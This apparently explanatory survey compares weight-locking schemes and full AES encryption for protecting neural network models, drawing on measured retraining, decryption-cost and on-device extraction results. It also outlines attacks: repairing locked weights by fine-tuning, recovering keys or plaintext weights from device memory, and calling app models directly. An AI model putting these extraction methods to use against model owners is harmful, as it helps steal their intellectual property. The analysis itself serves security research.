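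The last layer is a poor place for a lock because it only combines features that the earlier layers have extracted, and an attacker can relearn that step from a few examples. Yan's attack worked for the same reason.

Hiding one complete layer isn't necessarily enough either. *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (2022) measures the accuracy an attacker reaches when the owner hides every weight in one layer. Accuracy rose with the number of queries the attacker could make, but at different rates for different layers, and the paper concludes that an effective lock has to hide many weights. An attacker can query a working copy of the model to label any images they have, so a licensed user who attacks the lock needs no labelled data of their own.

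AdaLoc hides more than AdvParams does, setting the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer to zero. Wang and colleagues gave an attacker up to 20% of the training data. The attacker reached at most 28.3% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 92.60% for authorised users. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 26.6% and 91.26%, and on CIFAR-100 they were 6.1% and 88.88%. These are the strongest results for any selective lock in this section, but a thief with that much data could do better by training a new model. A fifth of Fashion-MNIST is 12,000 images, enough to train an ordinary classifier from scratch to well above 80%.

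Zeroed neurons may explain part of this. AdaLoc sets the weights into and out of a chosen neuron to zero. If the neuron has no bias (a constant added to its sum), it always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights get a gradient of zero. Its incoming weights also get a gradient of zero, because the neuron has no effect on the network's output. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore leaves all these weights at zero, however long it runs. A thief who noticed the block of zeros could replace them with small random numbers before training.

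Wang and colleagues began with image classifiers already trained on ImageNet. Anyone can download such models, which gives the thief an even better starting point. A fair test would fine-tune the public model on the same 20% of the data to see whether starting from the locked file works any better, but the paper doesn't include one.

### Repairing an image generator

Ahn and colleagues tested a much larger model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. They locked one copy with LoREnc, which removes the strongest patterns from each protected matrix, and another with NNSplitter, which altered 2,295 of the model's more than 800 million weights. They then fine-tuned each locked model for one pass over 100 to 100,000 samples. The table gives the CLIP scores of the repaired models. The original scored 0.267.

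| Training samples | NNSplitter | LoREnc |
|---|---|---|
| None (locked) | 0.187 | 0.118 |
| 100 | 0.240 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 0.267 | 0.159 |
| 10,000 | 0.267 | 0.211 |
| 100,000 | 0.251 | 0.231 |

After retraining on 1,000 samples, the NNSplitter model matched the original. The batch size was 32, so this took only about 32 updates. Stable Diffusion's developers used hundreds of millions of captioned images, so 1,000 samples would be far too few to train an image generator from scratch. The locked weights clearly helped, even without a formal baseline for comparison.

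LoREnc resisted retraining much better, but Ahn and colleagues overstate the result when they say performance stays far below the original even with 100,000 samples. The retrained model's score of 0.231 closes about three quarters of the gap between the locked model and the original. The NNSplitter model's score fell to 0.251 with the same data, so fine-tuning on this dataset may itself reduce quality somewhat. If so, the retrained LoREnc model was closer to the best score achievable in practice than it appears from the table.

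Removing more patterns slowed the recovery. After 100,000 samples, the score was 0.249 with one pattern removed from each matrix, 0.231 with the default four, 0.220 with 16 and 0.187 with 64. The locked models all started at about the same score, between 0.118 and 0.132, so testing them only before retraining would not have shown how much they differ in resisting it.

A single pass over the data is also a mild attack. With 100 samples, it makes only four updates, and a thief could repeat the data many times. The thief could also exploit the lock's form. By default, LoREnc removes four patterns from each matrix, and a LoRA adapter of rank four adds four patterns to a matrix. Training such an adapter would limit the search to changes of the right kind and require learning far fewer numbers. Ahn and colleagues don't report this attack, so it is uncertain how much it would help.

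### Large language models

For a thief with a stolen language model, training from scratch is usually too expensive to consider, and the realistic alternative is a public model. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) makes this comparison for locks that disguise the weights of models on users' devices. Fine-tuning the disguised weights gave worse results than fine-tuning the public model, so the gain was negative. (The locks still failed, because another attack recovered the weights first and then did almost as well as someone with the unprotected model.)

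Locked weights can be a bad starting point for retraining even if they are scrambled less thoroughly than Deep-Lock's. But the result depends on the thief having a good public model to start from instead. If the owner trained the model from scratch and it is much better than any public model, even damaged weights could be worth repairing.

Another lock is designed to make fine-tuning expensive. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) compares a locked language model with the unlocked original at four learning rates. The locked model took 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best loss as the unlocked model took to reach that same loss, and it never matched the unlocked model's best. Each training step is also harder to speed up than ordinary use of the model. But fine-tuning usually costs so much less than the original training that a well-funded thief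 could still pay 4.8 times as much. The comparison also uses the unlocked model, which the thief doesn't have, so it doesn't show whether the thief would do better to fine-tune the locked weights or a public model.

None of these experiments varies the share of readable weights, the amount of attack data or the size of a large language model while keeping the other two fixed. Ahn and colleagues measured how badly LoREnc damages GPT-2 and Llama 3, but retrained only Stable Diffusion. Wang and colleagues tested AdaLoc on small language classifiers but ran their restoration attack only on images, and left large language models for future work. Yan locked language models with up to half a billion weights but ran the fine-tuning attack only on the digit network.

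The image results give some reason to expect that selective locks would protect large language models poorly. A thief could read most of the weights, which could cost tens of millions of dollars to train from scratch. Suitable data would also be easier to get than for an image classifier. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so the thief could try to repair general language ability with unlabelled public text. Specialised skills that the owner taught with private data would probably be harder to restore.

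Full encryption with a standard cipher avoids this problem for models of any size. The ciphertext contains no usable features, so a thief without the key has to start from random weights or a public model.

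## How much time and memory does decryption add?

Full encryption leaves a thief nothing to retrain, but it also means that an authorised user's software has to decrypt every weight before the model can run. The cost depends on how much data there is, how fast the cipher runs, and how often the software repeats the work:

added time = (bytes decrypted ÷ decryption speed) × number of repetitions

The software can decrypt the weights once when it loads the model, once per query, or every time the processor reads them from memory.

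### One model, three schedules

A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 GB. At an illustrative speed of 5 GB/s, decrypting it takes 3.2 seconds.

A language model runs once for every token it generates, and each run normally uses nearly all the weights. A graphics card with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read 16 GB of weights, so a single user can't get tokens more often than that. In practice, Zhu and colleagues got one token every 8.6 milliseconds, or about 116 per second, from an unencrypted Qwen3-8B in vLLM.

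| When the software decrypts | Added time | Time without decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day, at load | 3.2 seconds | 24 hours |
| Once per 500-token answer | 3.2 seconds | At least 2.4 seconds |
| Once per token of that answer | 26 minutes 40 seconds | At least 2.4 seconds |

Nobody would notice the first delay. The second would annoy someone waiting for a reply, and the third makes the model unusable.

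A server that generates the next token for 100 users at once needs to decrypt the weights only once for all of them. This lowers the average decryption time to 32 milliseconds per token, but each user still waits more than three seconds for each token.

### How fast is AES?

Most modern processors have built-in instructions for AES. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a measured peak of about 13.9 GB/s for AES-GCM with a 256-bit key on one core of an Intel server processor. Zhu and colleagues' CryptoTensors library decrypted a tensor of about 300 MiB in 0.0554 seconds, or about 5.6 GB/s. The illustrative 5 GB/s is therefore realistic, if slightly low.

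*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer delay. Using AES to protect the KV cache, the intermediate results that a language model keeps so that it doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens, added 3,020.9 milliseconds per gigabyte. That is nearly as long as the 3,438.5 milliseconds the model needed to compute each gigabyte of cache. Luo and colleagues call this prohibitive.

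| Measurement | Speed | Time for 16 GB |
|---|---|---|
| AES in serial PyTorch code (Luo and colleagues) | 0.33 GB/s | 48 seconds |
| CryptoTensors, including copying (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.76 GB/s | 21 seconds |
| CryptoTensors, cipher only (Zhu and colleagues) | 5.6 GB/s | 2.9 seconds |
| One processor core at its peak (Asad and Grunseid) | 13.9 GB/s | 1.2 seconds |

The slowest and fastest results differ by a factor of about 40, though all four involve AES. Luo and colleagues deliberately measured a worst case, using serial PyTorch code without custom programs for the graphics card. Their figure may also include encryption as well as decryption. At 13.9 GB/s, a gigabyte of cache would take 72 milliseconds, or about 2% of the time needed to compute it. The result from Luo and colleagues is a reason to avoid their implementation, but it doesn't show that AES is too slow for language models.

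Several cores can share the work because AES-GCM encrypts each block separately, but software doesn't always use them. When Asad and Grunseid copied encrypted data to a graphics card, Nvidia's software used only about one core's worth of encryption per card. Adding threads reduced the speed from 10.2 GB/s with one thread to 5.4 GB/s with 16.

Decrypting in small pieces is also slower, because each call to the cipher has a fixed setup time. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the cipher took about 0.77 nanoseconds per byte for 4 KB pieces and about 0.1 nanoseconds per byte for 64 MB pieces. At those rates, 16 GB would take about 12 seconds in 4 KB pieces and 1.5 seconds in 64 MB pieces. CryptoTensors encrypts whole tensors, so it repeats the setup only a few hundred times. SecNeuron encrypts neurons separately, and a neuron with 4,096 incoming weights takes up only 8 KB at 16 bits, so a scheme like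 this could lose much of the cipher's speed.

### Why copying takes longer than decrypting

CryptoTensors decrypts at load, which should make it cheap. But loading Qwen3-8B through the library in PyTorch took 24.7 seconds with encryption and 0.4 seconds without. The cipher accounts for only about three of those seconds. Zhu and colleagues timed each step for the 300 MiB tensor, both in PyTorch and in NumPy, a widely used library for arrays of numbers:

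| Step | PyTorch | NumPy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the encrypted tensor | 0.1851 s | 0.1813 s |
| Decrypting it | 0.0554 s | 0.0550 s |
| Turning the result into a Python object | 0.1683 s | 0.1682 s |
| Total, including small remainders | 0.4095 s | 0.4048 s |

The library's core is written in Rust, while most AI software uses Python. The library copies the ciphertext into a new buffer to decrypt it safely, then copies the plaintext into a form that Python can use. The two copying steps take more than six times as long as the decryption.

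The first copy ran at only about 1.7 GB/s, well below the normal speed of server memory, even though copying only requires the processor to move bytes. A likely reason is that the operating system provides memory in small pages, typically of 4 KB, and has to find and clear each new page before a program can use it. A 300 MiB buffer needs about 76,000 pages. The cipher, by contrast, works on data already in memory and has dedicated instructions to speed it up.

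Encryption doesn't require either copy. AES-GCM doesn't change the length of the data, so a program could read the ciphertext into its final location and decrypt it there. Zhu and colleagues say they made only minimal changes to the Safetensors code and plan to remove redundant buffers. Without the extra copying, the added time should be much closer to three seconds than to 24.

The reported percentages can be misleading because they depend on how fast the unencrypted model loads. Encrypted Qwen3-8B took about 24 seconds to load in both PyTorch and NumPy, but this was an increase of about 6,000% in PyTorch and only 132% in NumPy. PyTorch can use an ordinary Safetensors file without copying it, while NumPy makes a copy and takes 10.5 seconds to load the unencrypted model.

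Even the PyTorch baseline is faster than a user would normally see. Zhu and colleagues kept the files on a 7,200 rpm hard disk, which typically reads around 200 MB per second, so loading 16 GB should take about 80 seconds. The baseline took 0.4 seconds, so the operating system must still have had the file in memory, probably from an earlier repetition of the test. If the model had to be read from disk, another 24 seconds would be a much smaller relative increase, and a program could avoid most of that delay by decrypting one tensor while the disk read the next.

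### Startup and running speed in practice

Zhu and colleagues also measured complete programs. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Program and file | Loading time | Tokens per second | Main memory at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, unencrypted | 4.6 s | 22.0 | 5.3 GiB |
| Transformers, encrypted | 25.6 s | 22.3 | 8.7 GiB |
| vLLM, unencrypted | 1.7 s | 115.9 | 10.8 GiB |
| vLLM, encrypted | 27.1 s | 112.9 | 11.0 GiB |

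Once the model had loaded, encryption made little difference to its speed, as the cost model predicts, because both programs then work with plaintext. The small differences go in opposite directions and are probably noise.

In vLLM, encryption added about 25 seconds, enough time to generate roughly 2,900 tokens. vLLM then took another two minutes to produce its first token, whether or not the file was encrypted, so the complete startup rose by 21%, from about 124 seconds to 150. For a server that starts once a day, the extra time is about 0.03% of the day. The delay matters more for a service that starts new copies of a model whenever demand rises, or for a phone app that loads its model each time the user opens it.

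The delay grows with the size of the model. Loading the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 in vLLM took 112 seconds with encryption and 7.6 seconds without it. Faster decryption code would help large models most, because at 13.9 GB/s a single core could decrypt this model's roughly 66 GB in less than five seconds.

The owner encrypts the file once for each release. Saving Qwen3-8B took 37.7 seconds with encryption and 24.2 seconds without, and again most of the difference came from copying.

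### Three copies in memory

Copying also explains why CryptoTensors uses so much memory. When Zhu and colleagues loaded every tensor of Qwen3-8B in PyTorch, peak memory was 15.5 GiB without encryption and 45.9 GiB with CryptoTensors. At the peak, the process held the ciphertext, the decrypted buffer and the finished Python object, each about the size of the model. In NumPy, CryptoTensors peaked at 45.4 GiB, but this was only 51% more than without encryption because the unencrypted version already kept two copies.

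A computer with 32 GB of memory could therefore hold the model but fail to load it this way. The complete programs needed much less extra memory. Transformers used 3.4 GiB more main memory than before, and vLLM hardly any more. They presumably move each tensor to the graphics card and release the temporary copies as they go. Memory use on the card, where memory is usually scarcer, did not change in either program.

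Decrypting the weights in place would need almost no extra memory. The software could also decrypt one tensor at a time into a temporary buffer, which would limit the extra memory to the size of the largest tensor.

Decryption adds to memory use only if the software keeps the ciphertext as well as the plaintext model. Ahn and colleagues reject full encryption for phones partly because the device would have to load the plaintext model into memory, but an unprotected model has to be loaded too. The version of Stable Diffusion's main network they tested has 873 million weights, or about 1.7 GB at 16 bits. Even at 1 GB/s, a phone could decrypt it in less than two seconds when the app opens.

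### Decrypting for every query

Deep-Lock decrypts the whole network for each query. The Deep-Lock paper calls the added time small for the two simpler datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and higher for CIFAR-10. But according to an outside reading of the paper's timing chart, prediction time more than doubles. The researchers ran the decryption as sequential software on an Intel Xeon processor. A parallel version should be faster, since each weight can be decrypted independently.

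The difference between datasets fits the cost model, since the CIFAR-10 network has about 14 times as many weights to decrypt as the MNIST network. At four bytes per weight, the CIFAR-10 network still takes up only 5 MB, which a cipher running at 5 GB/s could decrypt in a millisecond. The relative increase in inference time can nevertheless be large because classifying one small image also takes very little time.

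The relative overhead of decryption also depends on how often the network uses each weight. A convolutional layer may use one weight a thousand times on a 32 by 32 image, so decrypting it takes little work compared with the calculations that use it. A fully connected layer uses each weight only once per image, so decrypting a 32-bit weight, with one XOR and four table lookups, can easily take more work than the multiplication that follows.

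Language models are closer to the second case when they generate text, since they use most weights once per token. Deep-Lock's results on small image classifiers may therefore understate the delay for a language model. The software could instead decrypt the weights once per answer, which would bring the delay back to a few seconds per answer. However, the plaintext would then stay in memory until the answer was finished, so on a busy server it would almost always be in memory.

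Decrypting the weights for each query may save memory. If the software decrypts one layer, uses it and discards the plaintext before moving on, it never needs space for a second complete copy of the model. But a language model would then have to decrypt every layer again for every token.

### Decrypting at every read

Some chip designs keep the weights encrypted in memory and decrypt them as they enter the processor, so they must decrypt the whole model for every token. Ordinary software can't do this fast enough. If one processor core decrypts 13.9 GB/s, keeping up with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s would take about 240 cores doing nothing else.

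A dedicated circuit, called an encryption engine, can decrypt one piece of data while the processor works on another. The added time then depends on whether the engine can decrypt data as fast as the memory supplies it. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) reports that conventional memory encryption increased inference time on a graphics card by 39% to 60%. An encryption engine has about the same bandwidth as an ordinary processor's memory, but a graphics card's memory is much faster, so the engine slows the card down.

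Adding more engines reduces the delay. In *GuardNN* (2020), an FPGA design with three AES engines had a slowdown below 3.1% in all eight configurations tested. A fourth engine would reduce the maximum to 1.9%, but each engine used 8.2% as many of the chip's basic logic elements as the entire unprotected design. A large graphics card processes far more data than an FPGA, so a card with several terabytes per second of bandwidth would need many more engines.

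The graphics card could in principle do the decryption itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that AES-GCM takes about 75 operations per byte, and that an Nvidia H100 can perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit integers. Decrypting 3.35 TB/s would use about 13% of that capacity. This figure is probably too low, because the card reaches its full rate only when it multiplies matrices, and AES consists largely of table lookups and XORs.

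According to the same report, hardware can compute the AES part of the cipher before the data arrive, leaving only an XOR and the authentication check. This works well for data in transit. For weights that stay in memory, the precomputed bits would take as much space as the model, and anyone who could read both the bits and the encrypted weights could recover the original weights with a single XOR.

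When a model's weights don't fit on the card, some must be encrypted repeatedly during inference. In *PipeLLM*, Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran OPT-66B, a 132 GB language model, on an H100 with 80 GB of memory, so some weights had to be copied from main memory repeatedly. With the card's confidential computing mode on, the processor encrypted every transfer, and copying slowed from 55.31 GB/s to 5.83 GB/s. This would reduce throughput by 89.5% if copying took up all the time. The largest drop in throughput they measured was 88.2%.

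They then predicted which weights the card would need next and encrypted them in advance, while the card was still computing. This kept the loss below 19.6% across the models they tested. The formula at the start of this section therefore gives an upper limit when software can overlap encryption with other work. (Homomorphic encryption avoids decryption altogether, but Zhu and colleagues note that it takes several minutes per run even for a model with about 100 million weights.)

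### What selective locks save

AdvParams encrypts very few weights, so decryption takes only 48 subtractions for the traffic-sign network and 23 for the Fashion-MNIST network. A program could repeat these subtractions for every image without a noticeable delay, since running the traffic-sign network already means processing more than 23 million weights.

If the owner encrypted AdaLoc's much larger key with AES, decrypting its 800 MB at 5 GB/s would take 0.16 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for the whole 8-billion-weight model.

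Those savings matter if the software decrypts the model for every query. If it decrypts at load, selective encryption saves at most about three seconds of cipher time for a 16 GB model and leaves most of the weights readable in the file. It can save more in an inefficient implementation such as CryptoTensors, where each encrypted tensor also causes extra copying. When Zhu and colleagues encrypted a random 10% of Qwen3-8B's tensors, writing the file took about 5% longer than writing it unencrypted. Removing the unnecessary copies would also reduce the overhead, without exposing any weights.

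LoREnc adds the missing patterns to the result during each run instead of restoring the original matrix, so every run needs a little extra computation. On a smartphone, Ahn and colleagues measured 0.463 seconds with LoREnc and 0.462 without, an increase of 0.22%. They timed only the middle block of Stable Diffusion's main network because the phone didn't have enough memory for the full network. A difference of one millisecond is too small to mean much without repeated measurements.

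Counting operations gives a better idea of the cost for the whole network. Ahn and colleagues calculate that LoREnc increases computation by 0.40% and the number of parameters by 0.19%. This is plausible, since applying four extra patterns to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 0.2% as many multiplications as applying the matrix itself.

The added computation rises in proportion to the number of patterns removed. Removing 64 from each matrix made the image generator much harder to repair by retraining, but for a matrix of this size it would add about 3% to the computation on every run. Full decryption with AES takes a few seconds at load and adds nothing to later runs, so on a device that keeps its model in memory all day, LoREnc could use more computing time in total than AES.

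## What is exposed once the model is decrypted on the user's device?

Decryption at load is cheap because the software decrypts the model once and then leaves the plaintext in memory. A licensed user runs the model on a phone or computer they control, so they may be able to read that memory. The main objection to encrypting a model for such a user goes like this:

1. An ordinary processor computes with plaintext weights, so the weights must be in readable memory while the model runs.
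2. The device also has to hold or receive the key, or it couldn't produce the plaintext.
3. Whoever controls the device can read both.
4. The lock therefore protects only the stored file.

The reader who asked how these locks improve on encrypting weights at rest pointed out that the decrypted weights and the key both end up in the memory of an untrusted device, where the user can presumably read them.

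OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, provides no encryption of its own, according to its documentation for version 2023.3. A developer who wants to encrypt a model has to use other software, then decrypt the model into a temporary block of memory before OpenVINO can load it. In the documentation's sample code, the user supplies the password and therefore has the key from the start.

A phone's owner can't automatically read all of its memory, because the operating system keeps each app's memory separate. The owner has to get around this first, for example by jailbreaking the phone, which removes the manufacturer's restrictions. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a proposal for using secure hardware to protect language models on phones, treats jailbreaking as a realistic threat. On an ordinary PC, an administrator can usually read other programs' memory already.

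### Where the device keeps the key

Developers can store the key in several places. The table covers the case where the user fully controls the device but can't break into a security chip.

| Location of the key | Can the user get the key? | Can the user read the weights during use? |
|---|---|---|
| In the app's files | Yes | Yes |
| With the user, who types it in | The user already has it | Yes |
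| On a server that sends it after a licence check | Yes, once it arrives | Yes |
| In a security chip that passes it to the main processor | Yes, once the chip passes it on | Yes |
| In a security chip that decrypts the weights itself | No, if the cipher is sound | Yes |

Deep-Lock's basic design requires the user to supply the master key with every query. The unlocking method is public, so a user who has that key can decrypt the file once and keep the result, without needing to read the device's memory.

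Alam and Mukhopadhyay suggest equipping deployed devices with a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that handles keys and other short pieces of data. TPMs are far too slow to decrypt a large model, so in practice the chip would have to pass the key to the main processor, which would put it in ordinary memory for each query.

Even if a faster chip did all the decryption, it would still have to send plaintext weights to the processor that multiplies them by the input, and the user could copy them there. The user couldn't calculate an AES key from those weights, but could probably calculate a Deep-Lock key, because under the standard key schedule four suitable weights are enough to recover the master key that the chip was meant to protect.

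Once a user has copied a model's decrypted weights, hiding the key no longer protects that model, though it still helps if the same key unlocks other models or future updates. Giving each customer a different key has the same limit, because every copy decrypts to the same weights. The owner can retire a leaked key, but that doesn't stop anyone from using weights that have already been copied.

### Decrypting again for every query

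Alam and Mukhopadhyay answer the objection by saying that Deep-Lock decrypts the weights again for every query, so it never leaves the unlocked model in memory. They argue that this makes it hard to steal the model directly.

Deep-Lock keeps the weights encrypted at most between queries. Its unlocking algorithm goes through all the weights before the network makes a prediction, so the complete plaintext model is in memory from the end of decryption until at least the end of the prediction. For a small image classifier, this may be a few milliseconds. For a 500-token answer from Qwen3-8B, it would be about 4.3 seconds at the speed that Zhu and colleagues measured, if the software decrypted the weights once per answer.

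The decrypted weights may also remain in memory after the query. When a program releases a block of memory, the old contents normally stay there until something overwrites them. A well-written program would erase the weights before releasing the memory, but the published algorithm has no such step.

Decrypting the weights for each query helps against someone who steals a laptop while the model is idle. It does little against a licensed user, who can send any number of queries at any time and pause the program halfway through one. The user needs to copy the weights only once, so a shorter exposure makes copying less convenient but doesn't prevent it.

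### One layer at a time

A network runs its layers in order, so the software can decrypt one layer, compute its output and remove the plaintext before moving to the next. Cai and colleagues do this with their selective lock for in-memory chips, and call the method runtime encryption scheduling.

To avoid delays, the scheduler unlocks the next layer while the current one is still computing. The user waits only for the first layer to be unlocked, which takes a few microseconds in ResNet-101 because the lock alters just ten of that layer's weights. Cai and colleagues write that only one layer is ever in plaintext, but there must sometimes be two, because the next layer is unlocked early. A chip that starts a layer before the previous one has finished would leave more layers readable at once. Cai and colleagues discuss such chips but tested only the simpler schedule.

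When a model is decrypted one or two layers at a time, each weight is readable for a much smaller part of the query, but every weight is still readable at some point. If the model has 50 layers of equal size, reading the memory once gives a user one or two layers, or 2% to 4% of the weights. The weights don't change between queries, so a user who captures a different layer during each of 50 queries can combine them into the whole model.

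Cai and colleagues' selective lock also lets an observer recover a layer's secret key. The layer appears in memory both locked and unlocked, and the key is the difference between the two versions, which shows which weights the lock altered and by how much. This attack follows from the design, but nobody appears to have tested it. Cai and colleagues consider an attacker who physically reads the memory of someone else's device, and they don't analyse repeated readings by the device's user.

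The schedule also wears out the memory, since it writes to each altered weight twice per query. A memory cell that withstands a million writes would last 500,000 queries, or about six days at one query per second. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend using the method on devices that run the model only occasionally, such as phones that use it to recognise a face, or combining it with techniques that spread writes across the memory.

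Layer-by-layer decryption is most useful when an attacker sees the memory only once, for instance through a crash report or a stolen device. For a language model, it requires decrypting every layer again for each token, which causes the delays described in the previous section.

### What researchers recovered from phones

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested the objection on real apps in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, which they call the first large-scale study of model protection and theft on mobile devices. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) didn't encrypt their models, so anyone could get them by unpacking the app. Encryption was more common in the Chinese stores. On one of them, 360 Mobile Assistant, 66% of the machine-learning apps encrypted their models, compared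 with 26% on Google Play.

Sun and colleagues then tried to recover encrypted models from the memory of phones they controlled. They used simple methods to show what a knowledgeable but not especially skilled attacker could do.

| Stage | Number of apps |
|---|---|
| Selected for testing | 82 |
| Machine-learning feature ran during the test | 29 |
| Model recovered from memory | 18 |

Sun and colleagues recovered models from 62% of the 29 apps whose machine-learning feature ran (the paper says 66%), or 22% of all 82 apps. Many attempts ended before the app had loaded its model. Some Chinese lending and banking apps, for example, required a local phone number or bank account to register. A licensed user would already have these, so the 29 apps that ran are the better comparison for such a user. But 62% isn't an estimate for all encrypted models, because the researchers favoured widely used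 models when they chose the Chinese apps.

The recovered models included commercial products for recognising faces and identity cards. Because developers often buy the same model from a supplier, the 18 successful extractions affected 347 apps. One encrypted model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. When a supplier sells the same model to many developers, an attacker can therefore extract it from whichever app protects it least.

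Most of these apps did little to limit the exposure. Of the 15 recovered models the paper lists, 12 were still in memory when the app was about to free that memory. One lending app encrypted its identity-card model, then encrypted the archive that contained it. Another app encrypted the code that ran its model. Sun and colleagues recovered both models, because an app has to undo every layer of encryption before it can use the weights.

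Researchers contacted 12 major vendors, and five replied. One hadn't known that its models could leak. Two knew of no practical way to protect theirs, and one of these was waiting for hardware support.

### Later attempts and counts

Recovering models from memory doesn't always work. In a small pilot study for *THEMIS* (2025), Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that Sun and colleagues' approach failed on nearly half of the encrypted models they tried. Some extracted models lacked information needed to use them, such as descriptions of their inputs and outputs. In other cases, the app used an unfamiliar decryption function, and the researchers captured invalid data. They found a way to fill in missing information but didn't try to catalogue every possible decryption function.

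*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes a study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. In that study, advanced methods for getting data from memory worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

These failures are evidence that encryption makes theft harder, but they don't refute the objection, because general-purpose tools can miss plaintext in unfamiliar software. Huang and colleagues themselves consider theft from devices theoretically impossible to prevent without system-level protection, such as a trusted execution environment.

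The studies define encryption differently, so it is hard to tell whether more developers now encrypt their models. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018) found most models exposed and identified no machine-learning framework that helped developers encrypt them. It counted models in unfamiliar file formats as encrypted, whereas Sun and colleagues counted only files whose bytes looked almost completely random.

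*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) used the same randomness threshold as Sun and colleagues to identify encrypted models in 1,511 popular machine-learning apps from Google Play. Only 5.6% of the apps used encrypted models, compared with 26% in the earlier study. Of the 15,435 models in the apps, 61% were in plaintext, 37% used custom formats and 2% were encrypted. The two studies selected apps differently, so the lower figure doesn't prove that encryption became rarer, but it gives no sign that encryption spread. The app data date from September 2021 and can't represent the market in 2026.

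### Using a model without extracting it

In their best-known result, Ren and colleagues could reuse the models in 1,250 of the 1,511 apps (82.7%). Their tool finds the functions through which an app uses its model and calls them with inputs chosen by the attacker. The app then loads and decrypts the model as usual and returns the answer, so this kind of reuse doesn't require recovering the weights.

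| Form of the models | Apps tested | Apps whose models the tool could use |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 401 | 274 (68%) |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 (45%) |
| Custom format | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |

The tool succeeded more often with custom formats than with plaintext, so its success rate depends on more than how well the developer protected the file. Ren and colleagues examined 50 of the failures and found many technical causes, such as incomplete maps of the app's code and programs that timed out. The success rate was lowest for encrypted apps, but they don't explain why. Encryption alone shouldn't stop this attack, since the app still decrypts the model itself, but developers who encrypt their models may also protect the surrounding code better.

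An attacker who can only call the model can still run the app on a server and offer its functions to other people, though they can't fine-tune the model's weights or easily move it to other software. They can also query it without limit and train a copy on the answers. Ren and colleagues did this with a model that estimates whether a person is smiling. They used their copy to make adversarial images, and the share that fooled the original rose from 11% with 3,000 training images to 42% with 24,000.

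### How Apple protects Core ML models

*A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found 1,883 models of all kinds in 334 iPhone apps. It noted that Core ML, Apple's framework for running models on its devices, gives trained weights extra protection.

Pastuszak (2026) describes Apple's optional model encryption in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*. If a developer uses it, Apple's development software encrypts the compiled model with AES-128 and uploads the key to Apple's server. The phone downloads the key when the user first opens the app. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, manages the key and decrypts the model. Apple has made FairPlay's code very difficult to analyse.

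This is better than storing the key in the app, because someone who copies the app package gets only an encrypted copy of the model. Pastuszak, a security consultant, analysed the process but couldn't extract the key or decrypt the model. He was still able to run the model on his own inputs through the running app, a method he describes as ugly but sufficient for using other people's encrypted models.

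Apple's system kept the weights secret from one experienced analyst but didn't stop him from using the model. One failed attempt is weak evidence of what a better-funded team could do. The processor still needs the weights in a usable form, so the protection depends on how well Apple's software and hardware keep the user from reading them.

Apple doesn't encrypt all its own models. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 Core ML files from Apple's operating systems and devices, for models that do jobs such as filtering spam and predicting battery life. The learned weights were in plaintext in 368 of the files (32%). The rest weren't necessarily encrypted, and the researchers converted 155 previously unreadable model bundles into a form that software could load. The exposed weights totaled only about 370 MiB, so many of these models must be small,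 and Apple may not consider them worth protecting.

### What encryption still prevents

Encrypting a model stops people from simply copying it out of the app package. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how researchers recovered a model from SafetyCore, a Google service that checks images for sensitive content on Android phones. They found it in a stored file, so they didn't need to capture it while the service was running. Proper encryption would have blocked that route, but the paper adds that someone with privileged access to the phone could still have captured the model as the software loaded it. A model that an app downloads afresh each time and never saves can be captured the same way.

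Encryption also makes large-scale theft more work. A program can automatically unpack thousands of apps and collect their plaintext models. To recover encrypted models, an attacker has to run each app, get it to use its model, and often adapt the method to unfamiliar code. Sun and colleagues needed less than an hour for some apps and set a limit of two hours for each.

A few hours of work won't deter someone who wants a valuable model. Sun and colleagues estimated that stealing a commercial face-recognition model could save an attacker about $770,000 in development costs. The estimate is rough and assumes five engineers working for a year, but even a licence for such software cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year. The extra work is more likely to deter theft of a model that is cheap to replace or useful only inside its own app. And if many people have licensed copies, any one of them who recovers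 the plaintext can give it to everyone else.

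## Can hardware keep decrypted weights from the machine's operator, and at what cost?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to stop whoever controls the operating system from reading decrypted weights in memory. The processor reserves an area of memory that the operating system can manage but can't read, and the software decrypts the model inside it. If the hardware works, the machine's operator can store the encrypted file and run the model without being able to read the weights.

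The owner also needs to know that the key is going to a real TEE rather than a program imitating one. Attestation is meant to verify this before the owner sends the key.

### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single program in an area called an enclave. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer with its own operating system. As Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary key, and an AES engine in the processor encrypts data on the way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The plaintext stays inside the processor, so an operator who reads the memory chips gets ciphertext.

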